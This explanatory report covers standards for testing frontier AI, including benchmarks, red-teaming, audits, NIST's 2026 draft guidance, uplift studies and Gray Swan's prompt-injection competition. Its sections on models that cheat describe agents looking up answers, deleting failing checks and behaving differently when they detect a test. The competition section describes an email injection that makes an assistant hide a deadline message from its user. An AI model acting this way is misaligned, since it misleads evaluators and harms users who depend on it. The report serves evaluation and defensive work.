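# Standards for testing frontier AI: red-teaming, sandboxes, bug bounties and third-party audits

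## The testing mechanisms and what a standard would settle

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers, government institutes, paid outside firms and independent researchers test these models before and after release. They test what a model can do, such as write working attack code or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and what it tends to do when its instructions don't fully specify how to act. A structured test of either kind is called an evaluation.

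Most of this testing happens under private terms. Two testers of the same model may set different tasks, have different access and count successes differently, so nobody can reliably compare their results, and an outsider has little basis for deciding which to trust. Common testing standards are meant to fix both problems.

### The mechanisms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A program usually feeds the model each task, marks the answer and reports the share of tasks solved. Benchmarks cost little to run and anyone can repeat them, but the score also depends on how the tester runs and scores them. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem on any attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will record about 20%, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them succeeds will record 1 − 0.8¹⁰,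 or about 89%, for the same model and problems.

Benchmarks measure the model alone. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the AI system, another attempts it without, and the researchers compare their results.

In red-teaming, people or programs play an adversary and try to make a system fail. A red-teamer might look for wording that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, or plant hostile instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. Because red-teamers follow no fixed task list, they can find failures that benchmark designers didn't anticipate. For the same reason, two red teams rarely do the same thing, and it is hard to interpret a result in which no attack succeeded. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 3% per attack, since at that rate all 100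 would fail about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

Testing agents, which are models that take actions on a computer, requires an environment where they can act. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that prevents a model's actions from affecting outside systems. A testbed is a set of shared facilities, data and software on which many parties can run comparable tests. A testbed may contain sandboxes, but a sandbox on one company's servers does not make tests comparable between companies.

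A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a defined kind of flaw. Software companies have long run bug bounties for security holes, and some AI developers now run them for failures of their models' safeguards. Bounty hunters do things that a company's terms of service normally forbid, so a serious programme includes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows the programme's rules.

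A third-party assessment is any test or review by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment, in which the auditor uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor may also attach an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An outside laboratory that runs its own benchmark on a public chatbot has carried out a third-party assessment but not an audit.

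The level of access to a model limits what any of these testers can find. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces.

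| Mechanism | Who tests | Usual access | Question it answers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | Anyone who can run the model | Black-box | How many of these tasks does the model solve? | A score |
| Red-teaming | Specialists, volunteers or attack programs | Black-box, sometimes grey-box | Can an adversary make the system fail, and how? | Failures, with the inputs that caused them |
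| Sandbox | Whoever runs the evaluation | Control over the model's surroundings | What does the model do when it can act? | Logs of its actions |
| Testbed | Many parties on shared equipment | Set by the operator | How do systems compare under the same conditions? | Results that others can set side by side |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who accept the terms | Black-box | Does a defined kind of flaw exist? | Reports of single flaws, and payments |
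| Third-party assessment | A body independent of developer and customer | Anything from black-box to white-box, by agreement | Whatever the commission specifies | A report, public or private |
| Audit | A third party applying stated criteria | Non-public records and staff, sometimes the model's internals | Are the developer's claims true, and do its practices meet the criteria? | A conclusion, sometimes with an assurance level |

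A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a firm try a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Unlike a technical sandbox, it need not isolate the product from other computers. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one for AI, alone or jointly with other states. The firm agrees a plan with the national authority, develops and tests its system for a limited time, and receives an exit report that it can use as evidence of compliance. If it follows the plan in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the Act, but the firm remains liable for harm to others. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave governments until 2 August 2026 to have these sandboxes running, and in May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to delay the deadline by a year. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act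 in September 2025, which would let a company ask the White House science office for a waiver from federal rules, for two years at a time, while it tests an AI product.

### What a standard can fix

Vocabulary is the simplest thing to standardise. "Red-teaming" can mean an afternoon with volunteers or two months with weapons specialists, and a buyer who reads the word in a sales document cannot tell which. A standard could also set the method, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and whether the safeguards are on. A more modest reporting standard would let testers choose their method but require them to disclose it, along with the model version, the access they had and the tests that went wrong. That disclosure would be enough for a reader to see that the 20% and the 89% above describe the same model.

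A standard can also cover the tester. ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, sets requirements for staff competence, impartiality, equipment and record-keeping. Laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel follow it.

The pass mark is the hardest part of a standard to settle. Engineers can agree on how much current may leak from a kettle because they know roughly what current does to a human body. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much more likely an attack becomes when a model reaches a given benchmark score, and how much added risk to accept is a political question as well as a technical one. Tests and management processes can both be fully standardised without a pass mark. For example, a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by showing that it has the right procedures for assessing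 and treating risk, but the certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe.

The same text can carry very different force depending on who adopts it. Voluntary guidelines are advice that no one is legally required to follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, writes many of them. Consensus standards come from committees in which companies, governments and other interested parties comment and vote. The main bodies worldwide are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose joint standards carry the prefix ISO/IEC. In Europe, they are the paired committees CEN and CENELEC. Consensus gives a standard authority, but reaching it commonly takes around three years, and frontier developers release new models every few months.

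Following a consensus standard is voluntary until a legislature or a customer requires it. The EU gives some standards partial legal force. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, and once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may instead prove compliance another way. A contract can impose requirements faster, since a buyer can make a NIST guideline binding on a particular seller by naming it in the terms of sale.

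The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these rules because it creates no new regulatory requirements; Donald Trump called it morally binding. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The auditor does not yet have a finished standard to apply, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit the industry to set up a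 self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

### From standard to reliance: a coffee maker

UL 1082, a safety standard written by a committee, covers coffee makers like those in American office kitchens. It includes tests for surface temperature, leaking current and what happens when a part fails. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, examines private laboratories and recognises those competent and independent enough to certify products to such standards. This is a form of accreditation, an authority's formal recognition that a body is fit to test or audit. A recognised laboratory tests sample machines, writes a report for the manufacturer and, if the samples pass, allows the manufacturer to print the laboratory's mark on the product. Its inspectors return to the factory periodically to check that later machines match the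 samples.

The employer who buys the machine looks for the mark and never reads the report, because the regulator generally requires electrical equipment in workplaces to be certified. A fire inspector or an insurer can look for the mark too. None of them needs to know anything about leakage current. They rely on the report, which is based on the assessment. The assessment is credible because an authority has vetted the tester and a committee has agreed on the test.

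Testers assess frontier models and write reports, usually by agreement with the developer, but they seldom have a settled test to apply or an authority to vouch for them. A hospital or government office that wants to rely on a report therefore has to judge the method and the tester for itself, often without seeing the full text.

An AI model is also less stable than an appliance. One coffee maker is much like the next, but a developer can retrain a model, change its standing instructions or loosen a filter in an afternoon without changing the product's name. An assessment therefore applies only to the version and settings that the tester had. Factory inspection deals with this problem for appliances, and an AI scheme would need some equivalent, such as a rule on which changes require a new test.

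### The United States since 2023

The US government's main attempt to start such a chain was President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023. It defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. NIST lists three testing tasks that the order gave it: guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, guidelines for red-teaming, and testing environments, the last with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Companies developing the largest models, with an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, had to report their red-teaming results to the government. Those results were to follow NIST's guidance once it existed, which would have made the guidance part of a legal duty.

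NIST delivered part of this in 2024. In April it opened a challenge for testing generative AI, and in May it launched a programme called ARIA to study the effects of AI systems in conditions closer to real use. In July it published a first draft of guidelines on managing misuse risk and released Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. By then the Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to lead work on testing advanced models.

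Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research.

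The centre's next renaming had less to do with testing. It was almost certainly a result of an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the day of the accord. The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that he disliked calling anything "artificial". NIST edited its own topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By 24 November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it used in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft guide.

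In federal documents, "SI" (super intelligence) means AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives SI the definition that US law already gives artificial intelligence, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. In the meantime, both terms are in use. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found them side by side on federal websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Agreeing on words is the field's easiest task, but the order's usage conflicts with that of most developers, who use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses human abilities and may not exist yet.

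The centre's tasks changed little when it was renamed. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats, almost word for word, the centre's original 2025 tasks as reported by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. CAISSI is to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, which are the basis for testing some models before release. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It assesses foreign systems, including for hidden back doors, and works on evaluation methods with other departments and the intelligence agencies.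 Abroad, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards.

This mandate covers vocabulary, method and reporting, and compliance is voluntary. It includes no power to make a developer submit a model or to stop a release. It also doesn't include setting a pass mark or accrediting testers, although NIST has accredited laboratories in other fields for decades.

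## NIST's draft guidance on evaluating models

NIST's testing centre works largely by publishing voluntary advice. In 2026 NIST issued five documents for people who evaluate AI systems, covering automated benchmarks, the statistics of benchmark scores, monitoring after release, assessments tailored to one organisation, and uplift studies. The centre has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

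### Running a benchmark

NIST AI 800-2 is a guide to running automated benchmarks on language models. A NIST centre then called CAISI released a first draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI and outside evaluators. CAISI also hoped to help people who read evaluation reports before buying a system.

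The draft splits an evaluation into three stages. The evaluator first decides what to measure and picks a benchmark, then designs and runs the test, and finally analyses and reports the results. The first stage is easy to get wrong. For example, a tax office that wants a model to answer its staff's questions could pick a well-known benchmark of general legal questions because published scores exist for every major model, and learn very little about how those models handle tax rules.

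*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's four principles for designing tests: comparability between models, external validity (test conditions that resemble real use), cost control and performance optimisation. Performance optimisation, which most of the field calls "elicitation", means adjusting the prompts and settings until the model shows the level of ability that the test is supposed to measure.

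Making scores comparable across models often conflicts with eliciting the best performance from each one. Using the same prompt for every model can make some look weak because the prompt suits others better. Tuning the prompt for each model brings the scores closer to what each can do, but the scores then also depend on how much effort the evaluator put into tuning.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and adds detail for outside evaluators. The network was founded in November 2024 and consists of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Its members agree that the marking should be identical for every model. How far to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation.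 An evaluator who wants to know the limit of a model's ability should adapt the prompts and record each change and its effect.

Tuning can also inflate a score. If an evaluator tries many prompts on the questions used for the final result, the chosen prompt will suit those questions partly by luck. The network therefore recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the benchmark, and not looking at the remaining 20–30% until the final run.

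Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the settings of each run, including the reasoning effort and which company hosted the model. The host matters because some companies run compressed copies of a model or limit how much text it can take in, so copies with the same name can differ materially in ability. If a second language model grades the outputs, people should check a sample of its grades.

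The network's document covers only benchmarks, the easiest kind of test. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of what a model tends to do, and refers readers elsewhere for most of what is special about testing agents. Much of the worry about frontier models concerns these areas. Even for benchmarks, the members did not settle which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, or whether cheaper, cut-down versions of a test count as good practice.

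### How far a score carries beyond its own questions

A benchmark score depends on the questions as well as on the model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of a reported score such as 80%. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, because their staff will ask their own questions.

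If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and those questions are treated as a random sample from the wider population, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's generalized accuracy is 80%, give or take about 8 points. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

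On 100 questions, two models that score 80% and 84% could easily rank in the opposite order on another 100. The network's advice on tuning also makes results on small benchmarks less precise. If an evaluator holds back 25 of 100 questions for the final run, the margin of error on that run is about 16 points. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and for small benchmarks an evaluator may do better to tune on questions from outside the benchmark.

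Repeating each question reduces only part of the error. If a model always gets 60 of a benchmark's questions right and gets the other 40 right half the time, its accuracy is again 80%. The variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.10 comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question and 0.06 from differences between questions. If the evaluator asks each of the 100 questions *k* times, the standard error is √(0.10 / (100*k*)) for benchmark accuracy and √((0.06 + 0.10/*k*) / 100) for generalized accuracy.

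| Attempts per question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.2 points | ±7.8 points |
| 10 | ±2.0 points | ±5.2 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.8 points |

After a hundred attempts, the evaluator knows the model's accuracy on this benchmark almost exactly, but the estimate of its accuracy on questions outside the benchmark still has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Only new questions would narrow that margin. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that advertises a lead over a rival should specify which kind of accuracy it means.

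NIST also demonstrates a technique that other sciences have long used, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each question, and the odds of a correct answer depend on the gap between them. An AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The technique usually gives narrower intervals than plain averages but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

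NIST applied the technique to the answers of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models had the most difficulty with chemistry, and the question-writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. A model tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but its answer to a given argument question was more likely to change between attempts.

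### Whether accuracy is enough

The Princeton researchers want AI 800-2 to give much more attention to this kind of inconsistency. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would give the same score to any two agents that each complete 70% of 100 tasks. One agent might always complete the same 70, so its user can learn not to give it the other 30. The other might have a 70% chance at every task. Over five runs, it would succeed every time on only about 17 of the tasks (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and its user could not tell in advance which ones.

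The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures in four groups. They measured consistency by running each task five times, robustness by rewording instructions, rearranging data and simulating technical faults, and predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its actual results. To measure safety, they had a language model read the full record of each run, identify broken rules and assess how much harm the violations did. The agents often coped well with technical faults but failed when the same request was reworded. In a simulated customer service job, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

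Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may have broken the trend. Their case for separate measures doesn't depend on the trend, though, because the two 70% agents differ in a way that matters to any user. Cost is a stronger objection, since running every task five times in each of three wordings makes an evaluation fifteen times as expensive, and AI 800-2 also tells evaluators to control costs. Evaluators could reasonably save the full set of runs for agents that will act without a person checking their work.

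NIST does not appear to have answered the comment in public. It said from the start that it did not plan to publish the feedback, and in early December 2026 its news list for the centre included no final version of AI 800-2 that might have adopted the proposal. AI 800-3, published six weeks before the comment, already offers a way to measure consistency. The international network cites the Princeton research as further reading on agents.

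### Models that cheat

More questions and more attempts do not help when a model gets the right answer by cheating. CAISI has published research on how agents try to cheat on evaluations to raise their scores, and NIST (2026) listed that research in March with its work on securing agents. The network's document describes the main methods. A model may search the web for a benchmark's published answers, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. In programming tasks, a program usually marks the work by running a set of checks on the code. A model may delete the check that its code fails, so that the marking program reports that everything passed.

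Looking up answers can badly distort a comparison between models. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 tasks itself and looks up the answers to another 60. It scores 46%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so its legitimate score of 40% lies well outside the interval. It would also rank above a model that solved 430 tasks without looking up any answers. The evaluator cannot simply mark the 60 tasks as failures, because the model might have solved some of them without the shortcut. The fair remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

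The network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, carefully isolating the test environment, and using a language model to scan transcripts for cheating, with people checking a sample of what it flags. However, a model without internet access is less like the one customers will use, and a scanner mainly finds the kinds of cheating its designers thought of. A score is therefore good evidence of ability only if someone has examined how the model got it. A buyer who receives the score without the transcripts has to trust that this was done.

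Models can also gain an unfair advantage before a test begins if its questions were in their training data, which evaluators call contamination. In July 2026, NIST started a programme called AITE that scores models on test data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. It starts with models that handle both images and text. Secret questions prevent memorisation, but they don't prevent cheating during the test, such as deleting a failed check.

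Some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is a harder problem than cheating. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that detects a test could make itself look safer or less capable. The network asks evaluators to report any remark that shows a model has detected the test. However, a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and the network's members list measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

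### After release

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to keep measuring systems once people are using them. Another is that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real use. NIST published their report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which drew staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

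The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which check the system's function, the stability of the service, its quality for users, its security, its compliance with rules and its large-scale effects on people. It mainly lists gaps and does not recommend particular practices: companies share little information about incidents, nobody has a dependable way to detect deceptive behaviour, and it is unsettled who should do the monitoring and how often. Until that frequency is settled, a buyer cannot know how long a pre-release evaluation remains valid.

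NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a more practical attempt to measure AI in its real setting. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Systems go through what the framework calls Events and Tools, which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. For example, a benefits office might put a chatbot through a benchmark and a trial with its staff to collect data on accuracy and time saved. NIST released the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

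Because the framework lets each organisation choose its own tests, two hospitals could both follow the method properly and produce results that can't be compared. The framework suits an organisation deciding whether a system meets its needs, but is much less useful for deciding which of two frontier models is more dangerous.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

Uplift studies directly test whether a novice could use a model to do something dangerous in a laboratory. A model's score on a biology benchmark can't show this, because the novice might misunderstand the model's advice or might have found the same information with a search engine. NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers practices for running uplift studies. The centre released it on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

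The basic design comes from medical trials. Researchers choose a task and define success before they start. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, so that skill and motivation differ between the two groups only by chance. The group without it has ordinary resources such as internet search, and both groups get the same amount of time. Graders who don't know which group a participant was in then mark the results, and the difference in success rates between the groups is the uplift. If the real task would be dangerous, researchers substitute a harmless one that needs similar skills, though people may disagree about how similar it is.

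The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. If the success rates are *p*₁ without the system and *p*₂ with it, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

participants. The 7.84 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 people per group.

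| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36 |
| 20% | 35% | 135 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |

If 270 people each worked two eight-hour days at $50 an hour, their pay would total $216,000. Recruitment, grading and laboratory space would add to the cost, and a study of real laboratory work could last weeks. The developer might replace the model before the researchers had results.

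Small studies are cheaper, but their negative results are easy to misread. With 30 people in each group, a study would detect a true rise in the success rate from 20% to 35% only about one time in four. A developer could therefore truthfully report no significant uplift even though its model had nearly doubled the success rate. A useful reporting rule would require researchers to give the confidence interval for their estimate and the smallest effect their study was likely to detect.

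### Who should write the standards

NIST's guidance can feed into consensus standards, but the process is slow. In March 2025 the agency announced a pilot project called "zero drafts" to speed up AI standards and bring in more participants. NIST writes an early text, takes public comments and gives the result to a standards body as a starting point. It released an outline for a standard on AI testing in July 2025. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity". In late March 2026 NIST still listed the full draft as a next step, and the committee stage had not begun.

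It is also unclear how much good a finished standard would do. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report produced under an agreement with NIST, finds that there is no shared method for measuring what standards contribute to innovation and trust. Lane proposes that researchers set out how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, take measurements before and after its introduction, and compare the people it affects with a similar group it does not. The report does not test any standard this way. For AI 800-2, such a test could be fairly simple. Twenty teams would evaluate the same model on the same question, with half of them following the guide, and researchers would check whether that half's results agreed more closely than the other half's.

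The companies have been pressing for something faster. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists what an evaluation report should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it had, how the evaluators elicited its abilities and how they checked the results. This list closely resembles the advice from NIST and the international network, so there is already fairly broad agreement, at least in principle, on what to report.

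On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory federal testing rules and said that OpenAI would also work with other developers on industry standards "with or without government support". Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were modelling it on the US financial regulator that oversees brokers. On 28 September, the day before the White House accord, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, identified that regulator as FINRA and reported the new body's planned name.

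In between, on 21 September, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI fit together, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China and came shortly before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the United Nations. By 30 November, the company was proposing a starting point for shared safety standards on superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

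Developers are well placed to write standards because they have the models, the computing power and the most experience of evaluations going wrong. But they would also be writing the tests for their own products, and a small group of leading companies could choose requirements that suit its members and burden everyone else. The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks. FINRA is a private body, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. AI companies could refuse to join a voluntary body or leave it, and no agency would supervise it. Lehane says that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, which would partly answer this objection if Congress passed them.

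The international network is a more promising choice to write the technical parts, and none of its members sells a frontier model. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced their preliminary agreement two months later. The full document followed in July. Seven months is quick for ten governments, and they managed it by choosing a narrow subject on which they already mostly agreed and by producing advice with no legal force. Uplift studies and tests of agents would probably take them longer.

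### Whether the drafts age too fast

A common objection to this work is that frontier AI changes faster than anyone can finish a document about it. The record of the five NIST documents gives this objection some support.

| Document | Subject | First published | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | January 2026 | Draft; comments closed 31 March |
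| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark scores | February 2026 | Final |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | March 2026 | Final |
| AI 200-2 | Tailored assessments | August 2026 | Draft; comments closed 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | November 2026 | Draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 |

The two final documents are a paper on statistical methods and a survey of unsolved problems. The three meant as working guidance are still drafts. AI 800-2 has been a draft for ten months, and its comment period closed more than eight months ago. In those ten months, the Chinese company Z.ai alone released two successive models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, within about two months of each other. At the same pace, the guide to uplift studies would still be a draft in late October 2027.

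Much of the content, however, will not go out of date. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points for any model, and random assignment, recording the model version and keeping the logs will be as useful for next year's models as for this year's. The details that will go out of date include which benchmarks still separate the best models, which settings bring out their full ability and which tricks they use to cheat. Evaluators can also use a draft before it is final, as the international network did when it based its own document on AI 800-2.

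The delay does more harm to people who rely on evaluation results than to evaluators. Evaluators can take good advice from a draft, but accreditors need a settled text to assess laboratories against, and buyers who write a guideline into a contract need to know that it won't change during the contract. NIST could meet both needs by finalising the durable parts of AI 800-2 now and moving the details into a dated annex that it could revise every few months. The outline for its testing standard is already organised in roughly this way, with the methods in an appendix.

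## Red-teaming competitions and the search for a repeatable method

None of the five documents NIST issued in 2026 is a guide to red-teaming. The closest thing to a common red-team test is a series of public competitions in which anyone can attack the same models for prize money. The organisers set the goals, models and scoring, and attackers choose their own methods.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

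AI agents read emails, web pages and code that strangers may have written. In an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into that material, hoping the agent will follow them. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in this kind of attack, working with the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and several frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CAISI helped design the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises the results.

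*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. The agent used software tools in 18 of them, worked on code in 15 and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of one email, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

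Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%) and broke every model at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often, in 8.5% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 least often, in 0.5%. Excluding four scenarios from a trial wave, there were 37 scenarios, and attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them and Opus 4.5 in 13.

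More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Kimi's failure rate was 4.8%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between science score and failure rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on all the models. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A strong model will therefore look almost invulnerable to a tester who tries only attacks collected from weak models. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21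 scenarios and on nine models.

CAISI concluded that competitions are valuable for testing models that already resist known attacks, because people keep looking for new attacks, as real attackers do. It also thinks the differences between models can help users choose an agent.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the order stayed largely stable throughout. The percentages depend on unusual conditions. Attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers seldom have. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as measures of security in real use.

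Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, which keeps the test current but makes progress hard to measure. If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have been harder. Including one or two old models in every round would help to distinguish between these explanations.

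### Earlier exercises

The first well-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Each attendee could complete only one short task. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), testers under that kind of time pressure concentrate on failures that are easy to produce, so harder ones may go untested. The event could show that members of the public can make chatbots fail, and roughly how, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

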